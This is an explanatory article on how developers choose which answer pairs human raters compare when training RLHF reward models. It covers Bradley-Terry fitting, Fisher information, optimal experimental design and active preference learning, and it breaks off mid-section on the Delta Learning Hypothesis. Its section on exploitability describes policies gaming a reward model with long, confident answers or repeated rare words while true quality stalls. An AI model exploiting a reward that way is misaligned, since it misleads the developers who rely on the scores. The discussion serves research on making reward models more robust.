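# Choosing which pairs of answers human raters compare when training a reward model

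## What do raters compare, and how do their choices become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person, the rater, reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. The rater's task is also fairly easy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a full answer themselves.

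Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per choice on average, so a whole experiment needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. Judging two pages of text takes longer and costs more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At those prices, the choice of pairs matters, because paying for a label that only confirms what the reward model already predicts largely wastes the money.

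### One comparison, from prompt to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

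In a training loop, a comparison starts with a prompt from a stock of prompts. The policy, which is the language model being trained, samples several responses to it, and a rater sees two of them and picks one. Many interfaces also have the rater mark how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training on it. The label records only which response won, and both may be right or both may be wrong.

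The developers then refit the reward model on the labels collected so far. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced by a small new layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. Next, the policy samples fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the responses that scored well. The updated policy writes different responses, which can then go to the raters. Christiano and colleagues ran all three processes at once, with clips going to the raters, labels to the reward model and new reward parameters back to the policy. Language-model developers more often run the steps one after another, and some run them only once, on a fixed set of comparisons.

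### The Bradley-Terry model

Between the rater's choice and the score stands an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a score and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends on the two scores as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game in the same way.

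Fitting the reward model means running this formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so training looks for the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. In practice that means minimising the log-loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If the rater picks A in the example above, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, against the prediction, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is larger. One label alone would push the two scores apart without limit, but conflicting labels push them back together, so disagreement among raters helps determine the size of the gap. For example, when raters choose A 73% of the time over many showings, the loss is smallest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

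Tired raters misclick even on easy pairs, but the formula implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both, to get 101.2 and 100.2, still gives 73%. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 4 on a cooking question and a score of 2 on a tax question therefore can't be used to tell which answer is better, because no rater compared the two. This doesn't harm the policy, because it only has to choose among responses to the same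 prompt.

Liu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text (4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Fitting the weights then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so anything the responses share cancels out. This matters for choosing pairs because if both responses are equally polite, the rater's choice carries no information about how much weight politeness should get.

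### KL divergence and DPO

A reward model is reliable, at best, on responses like those the raters judged. A policy that trains hard against its scores will drift away from such responses, so developers measure the drift and charge for it. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point, known as the reference model. To compute it, one samples responses from the current policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages. Identical models have a divergence of zero. If the reference model split its answers evenly between two responses and the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. The policy then trains to maximise

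average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the price of moving. People in the field speak of "KL distance", although the quantity changes when the two models swap places and so is not strictly a distance.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the known solution to the problem above, in which the best policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward / β). Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The scaled log-ratio can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the labelled pairs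 train the policy directly.

DPO is stable and takes little compute, so many studies of pair selection use it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) trains policies with an online form of DPO, which uses fresh responses from the current policy, and compares an active selection method with random choice under equal labelling budgets. *CoAct* (2026) uses the same DPO objective and training framework for every method it compares, so the methods differ only in what gets labelled. These experiments measure the quality of a policy. A selection method could improve the scores implicit in DPO and still show no gain if the training or the final benchmark doesn't pick up the improvement. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by training both a reward model and a DPO policy on each set of selected pairs and reporting their results separately.

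### The default, and what it leaves undecided

In the standard recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the starting model answers each prompt twice and the two answers go to the raters. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) presents this as an algorithm called "passive exploration". The algorithm samples one response from the policy, keeps sampling until it gets a different one, and returns both.

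Random selection requires only that the two answers differ, so it can choose a pair that differs by a comma, or one in which an answer is so bad that the rater's choice is obvious in advance. It also ignores everything learned from earlier labels, even though a partly trained reward model is usually available and could be used to identify the comparisons it already predicts with confidence. But random selection takes no computation and doesn't depend on a possibly mistaken theory of which pairs are useful, and it is the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

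Improving on the default involves several decisions, and most published methods change only one or two of them. The first is which prompts to collect labels for. Another is which models write the responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes two common arrangements, sampling one model under different settings and using two different models. The South African example uses two different models.

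The next step is to choose which two responses to compare. If the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, they form 28 possible pairs, so 10,000 prompts yield 280,000 pairs, and the budget may cover only a small fraction of them. The eight responses are the candidate pool, and the formula or procedure that picks a pair from the pool is the selection rule. Rules can be very simple. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with labels from a language model, every response was rated, and the highest-rated one was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

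If all the labels arrive before the developers refit the reward model, the order of the comparisons doesn't affect which pairs a rule chooses. If they refit along the way, early labels can shape the choice of later pairs. Refitting after every label would be ideal in theory but is seldom practical with human raters. Lambert describes commercial labelling contracts that run for about six weeks, with data delivered weekly, so a rule that depends on the reward model will often use last week's version. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of pairs as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with getting the most from a limited number of measurements, and they also choose which rater to ask.

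### Two ways for a reward model to be good

Reward accuracy is the share of response pairs, among those kept out of training, that the reward model ranks the same way the raters do. Random guessing gets 50%. Reward accuracy is easy to compute, and most selection studies that fit a reward model report it or a similar measure.

Exploitability is how far a policy can raise its learned reward while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and repeated rare words that happen to raise the score because of a quirk in how the reward model was fitted. The general phenomenon is called over-optimization, and researchers study it by plotting learned reward and true quality against KL divergence during training.

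A selection rule can improve a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs without improving the policy trained on its scores, and vice versa. For example, a reward model might rank 95 of 100 held-out pairs correctly but give a very high score to any response that repeats a certain rare word. If no held-out response repeats it, the accuracy figure won't reflect the fault, but policy training can still exploit it because it favors whatever scores highly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* considers a prompt with three responses, where the reward model correctly identifies the best but cannot tell the second from the third. A policy that always gives the top-scoring answer loses nothing from this incomplete ranking. Labeling ordinary responses will tend to improve accuracy, since held-out pairs are mostly ordinary. Whether it also corrects the errors that policy training would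 exploit depends on which responses the policy learns to produce.

Measuring exploitability requires knowing the true quality of responses that no rater has judged, often a great many of them. This is one reason most experiments on pair selection replace human raters with simulated ones, usually a reward model or a language model. Christiano and colleagues had already used a simulated rater in 2017, alongside their human trials. It always chose the clip that had earned more of the game's real reward, so they could check the trained agent against the reward it was supposed to have learned.

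The other reason is cost. A study that tests five selection rules with 10,000 labels each needs 50,000 labels. At a dollar each, they would cost $50,000, before any repeat runs to check whether the result was luck. Lambert puts a label from a language model at less than a cent, which would bring the total under $500. *ActiveUltraFeedback* says it uses a simulated rater to make large, controlled comparisons of selection methods affordable, not to replace human judgement altogether. Its rater is a large language model that scores each response separately from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The model doesn't tire or misclick, so a rule that does well with it still hasn't been tested on the inconsistent choices people make.

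## How much does one comparison teach the reward model?

A label is worth paying for if it makes the estimate of what raters want more precise. Fisher information measures this gain in precision, and developers can estimate it before the rater answers. For a single pair, it depends on how uncertain the outcome is and how much the two responses differ in the features the reward model weighs. A useful pair needs both, so comparing two copies of the same answer provides no information because they don't differ, even though the outcome is completely uncertain.

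### Deriving the formula

Suppose a reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of its features. If w is the list of weights and the feature difference d is response A's feature values minus response B's, then the reward gap is w·d, the sum of each entry of d times its weight. The Bradley-Terry probability that the rater prefers A is p.

Now let h equal 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The log-probability of one label, which training tries to raise, is

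h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to the weights is

(h − p) d

so every label pushes the weights along the line of d, and the push grows with the surprise. If the model gives A a 73% chance, a win for A produces a push of 0.27 and a win for B a push of −0.73. When the weights are already correct these pushes cancel on average, because A wins 73% of the time. Fisher information is the average of the squared push. The square of (h − p) averages p(1 − p), which leaves

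information from one comparison = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The term d dᵀ, the outer product of d with itself, is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) derive the same formula from the standard theory of logistic regression.

This matrix is also the curvature of the log-loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, so the label narrows the range of weights that fit well. The curvature doesn't depend on h, so the label adds the same amount of information whichever answer the rater gives. Information from independent labels adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. With a single feature and 100 labels worth 0.25 each, the total is 25 and the standard error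 of the weight is 1/√25, or 0.2.

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. It equals 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 when the model gives one response a 90% chance of winning, and about 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which teaches us little about either player. The outer product depends on how the two responses' features differ. If both responses have the same value on a feature, that feature's row and column contain only zeros.

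### Four pairs and two features

Suppose the reward model uses two features, accuracy and friendliness, each with a weight of 1. The table gives four possible pairs. Total information is the trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the responses. Outcome entropy is another measure of how unpredictable the rater's choice is, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the rater is equally likely to choose either response.

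| Feature difference | Reward gap | Chance A wins | Outcome entropy | p(1 − p) | Squared distance | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.998 | 0.249 | 0.005 | 0.0012 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 99.97% | 0.004 | 0.0003 | 32 | 0.011 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.41 | 0.076 | 2.88 | 0.22 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.0 |

The two responses at (0.05, 0.05) are nearly identical, so the outcome is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, and almost any weights could have produced the label. At (4, 4), A is far more accurate and far friendlier, so nearly any plausible weights predict that A wins. At (1.2, 1.2), A is moderately better on both features, and B's occasional wins help to show how large the weights are.

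In the trade-off pair at (2, −2), answer A is more accurate and answer B is friendlier. The model predicts a tie because these two large differences cancel, so the prediction would change a lot if one of the weights were different. If accuracy had a weight of 1.5, the gap would be 1 and A would win 73% of the time. The same change in weight would move the prediction for the near-duplicate only from 52.5% to 53.1%. The trade-off pair provides about 1,600 times as much total information as the near-duplicate.

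But the trade-off pair only shows how the two weights compare. If both weights doubled, the predicted gap would still be zero, so no number of such labels could show how much accuracy and friendliness matter overall. The pair at (1.2, 1.2) measures the sum of the weights but not how that sum divides between them. A good set of comparisons therefore needs more than one kind of pair.

### Why near-duplicates look better than they are

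Ranking the four pairs by entropy alone would put the near-duplicate second, well above the pair at (1.2, 1.2), even though that pair carries 176 times as much information. A developer who picks pairs only because the reward model can't predict the winner will therefore tend to collect any near-duplicates in the candidate pool.

Robotics researchers met this problem before it arose with language models. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) examined "volume removal", a popular method that picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, it asks the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. In principle the answer halves the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

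Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a question with identical options maximises the volume-removal objective, even though the answer teaches nothing. With two options, the objective can't exceed one half, and identical options reach that limit. They attribute the method's good results in practice to imperfect optimisation, which usually stops at another question before finding this one. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) describes the same failure for options with similar features, where the robot's estimate doesn't settle which is better and the person is unsure too.

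The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is to maximise information gain:

information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the weights were known

For a near-duplicate pair, both terms are close to 1 bit, so their difference is close to zero. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, meaning that the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. When the remaining uncertainty about the weights is small, information gain is approximately ½ p(1 − p) dᵀΣd, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the current beliefs about the weights. This is the Fisher formula with more weight given to contrasts along which the weights are still uncertain.

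In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen language model responses to a prompt and picked out the least and most informative pairs. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and berries is negative or positive, and asks for no reasons. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater has to decide which reading of the comment is right.

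Their other prompt asks for the main reason, according to a supplied article, for Executive Order 6102, the 1933 American order against hoarding gold. Both responses in the least informative pair give the same reason in one sentence and differ only in small details, such as "rationale behind" instead of "reason for". The responses in the most informative pair also agree on the answer, but one supports it with a bulleted account of the gold standard and the Depression, while the other quotes the article and explains the rule that limited the central bank. A label on this pair would teach the reward model something about explanations but nothing about which answer is correct.

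Asghari and colleagues found these pairs by attaching 100 small networks to one reward model and measuring how much the networks' predicted choice probabilities varied, rather than by using Fisher information. Both measures are low for near-duplicates, where every network predicts nearly 50%. They differ on lopsided pairs. When the networks' predictions differ only slightly, their variance is roughly [p(1 − p)]² dᵀΣd, so it falls faster than Fisher information as the outcome becomes certain. Asghari and colleagues chose these examples because they are simple and extreme, and computed them before the model had seen any preference labels. The ranking would change as labels arrived.

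A selection rule can't find informative pairs in a pool of near-duplicates. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) give guarantees for DPO pair selection that assume every prompt has at least two candidate responses that differ enough in each direction the model needs to learn. Without such differences, some parameters stay unknown however many labels the developers buy. This is a reason to generate more responses than the raters will see, since another response usually costs much less than another human label.

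### Which reward gap is best?

The formula doesn't give a single best reward gap, because the answer depends on what stays fixed while the gap changes.

If two responses are a fixed distance apart in feature space and only the direction of their difference varies, the total information from comparing them is p(1 − p) times a constant. It is therefore highest when the model predicts a tie. For example, at a squared distance of 8, the difference (2, −2) has a predicted reward gap of 0 and gives 2.0, while the difference (2, 2) has a gap of 4 and gives only 0.14.

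A predicted tie is also the most informative comparison when every item has its own free score, as in a chess rating system. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish this original use of the Bradley-Terry model from the regression used in reward modelling, which computes scores from features. In the original version, each item acts as its own feature, so any two different items are equally far apart. Only p(1 − p) varies between pairs, and it is largest when the players are evenly matched. Even here, comparing an item with itself gives no information, as Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) note in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*.

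The advice changes when the direction of the difference is fixed and only its size varies. Suppose A is better than B in one particular way, and the question is how much better it should be. If x is the reward gap, the information is proportional to

x² p(1 − p)

For small gaps, doubling the difference roughly quadruples the information. For large gaps, the information falls because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than x² grows. The information peaks where its slope is zero, which gives x tanh(x/2) = 2, so x ≈ 2.4. At that gap, raters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 92% of the time. The pair at (1.2, 1.2) in the table is at this peak.

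Along a fixed direction, the most informative comparison is one whose outcome the model can predict about nine times out of ten. This is because the model can usually predict which response is better, and the labels are needed to estimate by how much. Suppose a feature's weight is either 0.8 or 1.2. If two responses differ by 0.1 on that feature, the stronger one wins 52% of the time if the weight is 0.8 and 53% if it is 1.2, and it would take thousands of labels to tell the two weights apart. With a difference of 2.4, the figures are 87% and 95%, which a few hundred labels can easily separate. With a difference of 8, they are 99.8% and 99.99%, so nearly every label is the same under both weights.

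Careless raters make the most informative gap smaller. If the rater answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the peak moves to a gap of about 2, where the stronger response wins 84% of the time. Lopsided pairs lose the most information. At a gap of 8, the random answers cut it by a factor of about 180, because a win for the weaker response is now far more likely to be a random answer than evidence about the weights. A near-tie loses only about a fifth of its information.

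Designers of consumer surveys can control contrast and probability separately because they invent the products that people compare. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derives designs that resemble the standard ones, except that one attribute is used to adjust the response probabilities. In a survey about cars, that attribute could be price. Unless someone edits the responses, a developer choosing among sampled responses is limited to the combinations of distance and gap that the policy produces. The formula can rank those combinations, but only experiments can show whether close or distant scores work better in real candidate pools.

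### D-, A- and G-optimal design

Adding the information from several comparisons gives one total matrix, M. Statisticians have several ways to reduce M to a single number, which they use to choose among sets of comparisons.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which shrinks the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. A-optimal design minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the estimated weights. G-optimal design usually minimises the largest variance among the predictions that matter. For a new pair with feature difference z, the variance of the predicted reward gap is zᵀM⁻¹z.

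These criteria can lead a developer to buy quite different labels. Suppose a developer can afford 200 labels and has only two kinds of pair available, (1.2, 1.2) and (2, −2). Maximising total information would put all 200 labels on the (2, −2) trade-off pairs. The determinant would then be zero, because the sum of the two weights would remain completely unknown. The table shows the split that each criterion gives instead. G-optimality is applied here to the predicted gaps for new pairs at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

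| Criterion | Labels on (1.2, 1.2) | Labels on (2, −2) | Determinant of M | Sum of weight variances | Largest prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 100 | 100 | 4,392 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| A-optimal | 150 | 50 | 3,294 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| G-optimal | 180 | 20 | 1,581 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

A- and G-optimality put most of the budget into the less informative pairs, because the sum of the weights would otherwise remain poorly known. D-optimality splits the budget evenly. From that even split, one more label of either kind raises the determinant by 1%. A trade-off pair carries nine times as much total information as the other kind, but it raises the determinant no further because the extra information is about a contrast that earlier labels have already measured well.

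Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality for reward models because it doesn't require inverting the matrix, as A-optimality does, or deciding in advance which predictions matter, as G-optimality does. It also helps when the features come from a neural network and have no natural units. Multiplying every friendliness score by ten would change the A-optimal choice but not the D-optimal one, because the rescaling multiplies the determinant for every possible design by the same factor.

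None of the three criteria directly measures whether the trained policy gives good answers. Han and colleagues derive one that does. They show that, near the best policy, the loss in the training objective is roughly a weighted sum of squared parameter errors. The weights come from how much the policy's own responses vary. If all the policy's responses are equally friendly, an error in the weight on friendliness costs nothing, and there is no reason to spend labels on it. Their criterion is

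trace(I × Σ⁻¹)

where I is the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's responses, averaged over prompts, and Σ is the average outer product of the differences between compared responses. (This is the linear case, leaving out a constant factor.) It resembles A-optimality, but with a price on each error that reflects its effect on the policy.

They prove that a DPO policy trained on n labels falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times this trace divided by n. They also prove that no method of estimating the parameters can reduce the shortfall, averaged over the possible true parameters, below a smaller constant times the same quantity. The upper bound holds only when there are enough labels. Both bounds assume that the policy's parameters can represent the best policy exactly, which is at best approximately true for a large language model.

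### The best design depends on the answer

Every entry in the worked example used the true weights. Ordinary linear regression wouldn't need them, because the information depends only on the measurements chosen, so an experimenter can plan the whole study in advance. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information also depends on p, which depends on the same weights that the labels are used to estimate.

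A wrong estimate of raters' weights can reverse the ranking of pairs. Suppose the developer believes both weights are 1, but raters actually give accuracy a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of 0. The trade-off pair at (2, −2) then has a gap of 4, and its total information falls from 2.0 to 0.14. The pair at (1.2, 1.2) still has a gap of 2.4 and provides 0.22, so it is more informative than the trade-off pair, even though the developer expected it to be less so.

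Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because it affects most models with yes-or-no outcomes. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues review the main remedies in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* and judge the general problem largely unresolved. A locally optimal design treats a guess at the parameters as correct. In a sequential design, the experimenter collects some labels, refits the model and uses the new estimates to design the next round. A Bayesian design averages over a range of plausible parameters, which requires the experimenter to state some prior beliefs (*Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, 2015).

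Kahle and colleagues work out how many labels a poor guess can waste in a small case with four items, each with its own score. When all four scores are equal, the D-optimal design spreads the labels evenly over the six possible pairs. As the scores move apart, the optimal design drops pairs one by one until it compares only neighbours in the ranking, with a third of the labels on each of those three pairs. In their example this happens when the scores are roughly 3.6, 2.9, 1.5 and 0. As the scores spread further, the even design eventually needs twice as many labels as the optimal one, because the outcomes for half of its pairs are nearly certain in advance. With eight items, only seven of the 28 pairs are neighbours, and the same reasoning gives a factor of four.

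Some methods avoid the problem by leaving p out. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, approximate the logistic model by a linear one, so that each pair contributes only d dᵀ. They can then choose all the pairs before collecting any comparison labels. This works tolerably if the gaps are modest, because p(1 − p) falls only from 0.25 to 0.105 as the gap grows from 0 to 2. But if the pool contains very lopsided pairs, the shortcut will favour them. In the worked example, the pair at (4, 4) would score 32 and come first, ahead of the trade-off pair, which would score 8.

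Han and colleagues face the same difficulty because they want to choose pairs before any labels exist. They use the reference model's parameters in place of the unknown best ones because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference model. In synthetic tests, where they knew the true reward, this substitute did almost as well as a design that used the correct parameters, and better than choosing pairs uniformly. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that errors in p are harmless, because their Σ leaves out p(1 − p). In the linear test, Σ didn't depend on the parameters at all, so the guess affected only how heavily each error was weighted.

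### Applying the formula to a neural network

A reward model built on a language model isn't linear in any features known beforehand. It's also so large that the Fisher information matrix for 7 billion parameters would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore usually apply the formula only to the last layer. If everything before that layer stays fixed, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that enter it, so those numbers serve as the features. With 4,096 of them, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

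Shen and colleagues first run every candidate response through the current reward model and record its last-layer features and score. For each possible pair, they subtract one response's features from the other's and use the two scores to estimate p. They then look for the batch of pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant. After annotators label that batch, they retrain the whole reward model, recompute the features and repeat. This is a sequential design in which the guess for p comes from the latest model.

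With 4,096 features, the determinant is zero for any batch of fewer than 4,096 comparisons, because each comparison contributes information along only one direction. The usual fix is to add a small positive number to each diagonal entry of the matrix. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior belief that the weights are probably not very large. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that includes the information from earlier batches, so that new pairs add to it.

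The last-layer method relies on several approximations. It treats the features as fixed, although training on the new labels also changes the layers that produce them. After retraining, a feature may no longer measure what it did before, and information computed with the old features doesn't carry over exactly. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the reward model was a small network on top of fixed text embeddings (lists of numbers from an existing language model), so they could retrain it on 10,000 labels in a few minutes and recompute everything. Retraining a full language model after every batch would take much more computation. Liu and colleagues note more broadly that methods based on optimal design often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

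The estimate of p can also be wrong, especially early in training. An overconfident reward model assigns extreme probabilities to pairs it hasn't learned to compare, so p(1 − p) is too small and the selection rule skips pairs that would have corrected the mistake. The covariance approximation is also unreliable with few labels, since it holds only when the estimates are fairly close to the true values.

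A more serious problem arises when the features omit something that raters care about. For example, two answers to the earlier question about the South African president might be identical except that one names Cyril Ramaphosa and the other Jacob Zuma. If the last layer represents tone and length but barely registers the name, the feature difference is close to zero. The formula then treats the pair as near-duplicates and assigns it almost no information, even though a rater would see an important difference. The label could teach the earlier layers to represent the name, but the last-layer calculation leaves this out because it treats those layers as fixed. Random selection would at least pick such pairs occasionally.

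Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal selection on last-layer features did well in their simulations. They suggest this is because language-model embeddings are already close to linear in what the reward depends on. They acknowledge that the method needs informative embeddings, and they leave open whether the embeddings that best capture human values differ fundamentally from those best for generating text.

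## Should the two answers be close in quality or far apart?

According to the Fisher information formula, the most informative pair is either a predicted tie or one with a moderate reward gap, depending on which pairs the candidate pool allows. Experiments with language models have also given mixed results. Some researchers get better reward models by labelling pairs that the model can barely rank, while others do better by pairing a very good answer with a bad one.

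### Labelling the pairs whose order is in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue for close pairs. They consider a developer who has a list of prompts with two responses each and wants a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. As labels come in, the developer computes a confidence interval for the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. If a pair's interval runs from 1 to 5, the better response is already clear, although the size of the gap is uncertain. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4, the estimate is more precise, but either response could be better. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, because only its order is still in doubt.

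G-optimal design would label the other pair, because it tries to shrink the widest interval wherever it lies. With z, w and M as before (a pair's feature difference, the true weights and the total information), the two objectives are

G-optimal design: minimise the largest √(zᵀM⁻¹z)

Zhao and Jun: minimise the largest √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |w·z|

The square root is the standard error of the estimated gap, and |w·z| is the size of the true gap. A standard error of 0.5 is small enough to rank a pair with a gap of 2 but far too large to rank a pair with a gap of 0.1, so the second objective requires more precision for close pairs.

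Nobody knows the true weights, so Zhao and Jun give an algorithm that estimates them in rounds. It starts with a warm-up batch from a G-optimal design. In each later round, it buys labels that narrow the intervals of the undecided pairs, refits the weights and drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold that halves each round. At the end, the developer has to buy a fresh label for every comparison from those rounds and fit the final model to the fresh labels alone. This step roughly doubles the labeling cost, but the proof requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels used in the final fit.

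The main term in the number of labels is provably close to the minimum for any method with the same guarantee, as long as the reward gaps are modest. The constant in the lower bound falls from about 1.6 when no gap exceeds 1 to 0.14 when gaps reach 4, so the result weakens quickly for lists that contain pairs far apart in quality.

For practical use they propose a simpler greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

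half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

A positive value means that the interval contains zero. Zhao and Jun work out a case where the greedy rule saves many labels. Each of d pairs tests a different feature, and every gap is 1 except for one small gap, ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, and needs on the order of d/ε² of them to settle the hardest pair. The greedy rule stops labeling the easy pairs once their intervals exclude zero, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, the greedy rule needs about 200 labels and the other rule about 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

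The greedy rule also gives near-duplicates a low priority. If a pair's feature difference shrinks to a tenth of its length, the half-width, the estimated gap and therefore the pair's value all shrink to a tenth. Uncertainty sampling, an older heuristic, labels the pair with the smallest estimated gap, so it can favor near-duplicates.

Zhao and Jun compared methods on 100 synthetic pairs with 15 features. In 60 of the pairs, the better response would win 65% to 73% of the time. In the other 40, it would win only 51% or 52% of the time, mainly because the feature differences were less than a sixth as long. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these 40, which all tested much the same contrast, and did far worse than every other method. The round-based algorithm settled more pairs than any of the five alternatives, at about 10,000 labels and at 20,000. However, a pair counted as settled when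 the estimated gap between its responses exceeded the estimated uncertainty, which is nearly what the algorithm optimises. The test also used many labels, since 20,000 averaged 200 per pair.

Zhao and Jun also tested the greedy rule on real human preferences, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. Their reward model was a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The rule chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Reward models trained on its choices ranked the answers in held-out pairs more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen by random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design or two other active methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to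 the fact that D-optimal design doesn't use the labels it collects. That objection doesn't apply to the version from Shen and colleagues, which refits the reward model between batches.

They also tested whether the better rankings led to better choices. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the trained reward models picked one of eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and two stronger reward models graded the picks. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, though its lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the differences could be due to chance.

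Ranking every pair correctly takes many labels, and a policy may not need it. Suppose the labels on a pair give the model information only about that pair. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 20 labels, while estimating a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 6,400. Yet a policy that prefers the wrong answer in the closer pair loses only 0.05 of reward. If two answers are exactly tied, like the accurate one and the friendly one in the earlier example, there is no correct order for any number of labels to reveal.

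### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

The case for large quality gaps comes mostly from research on training policies. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference, or delta, between two answers, even if both are worse than what it already writes.

They first showed this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it nearly unchanged, at 6.1. So the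 model learned from the difference between the paired responses, but it learned only whether to use more or fewer headings, not how many to use.

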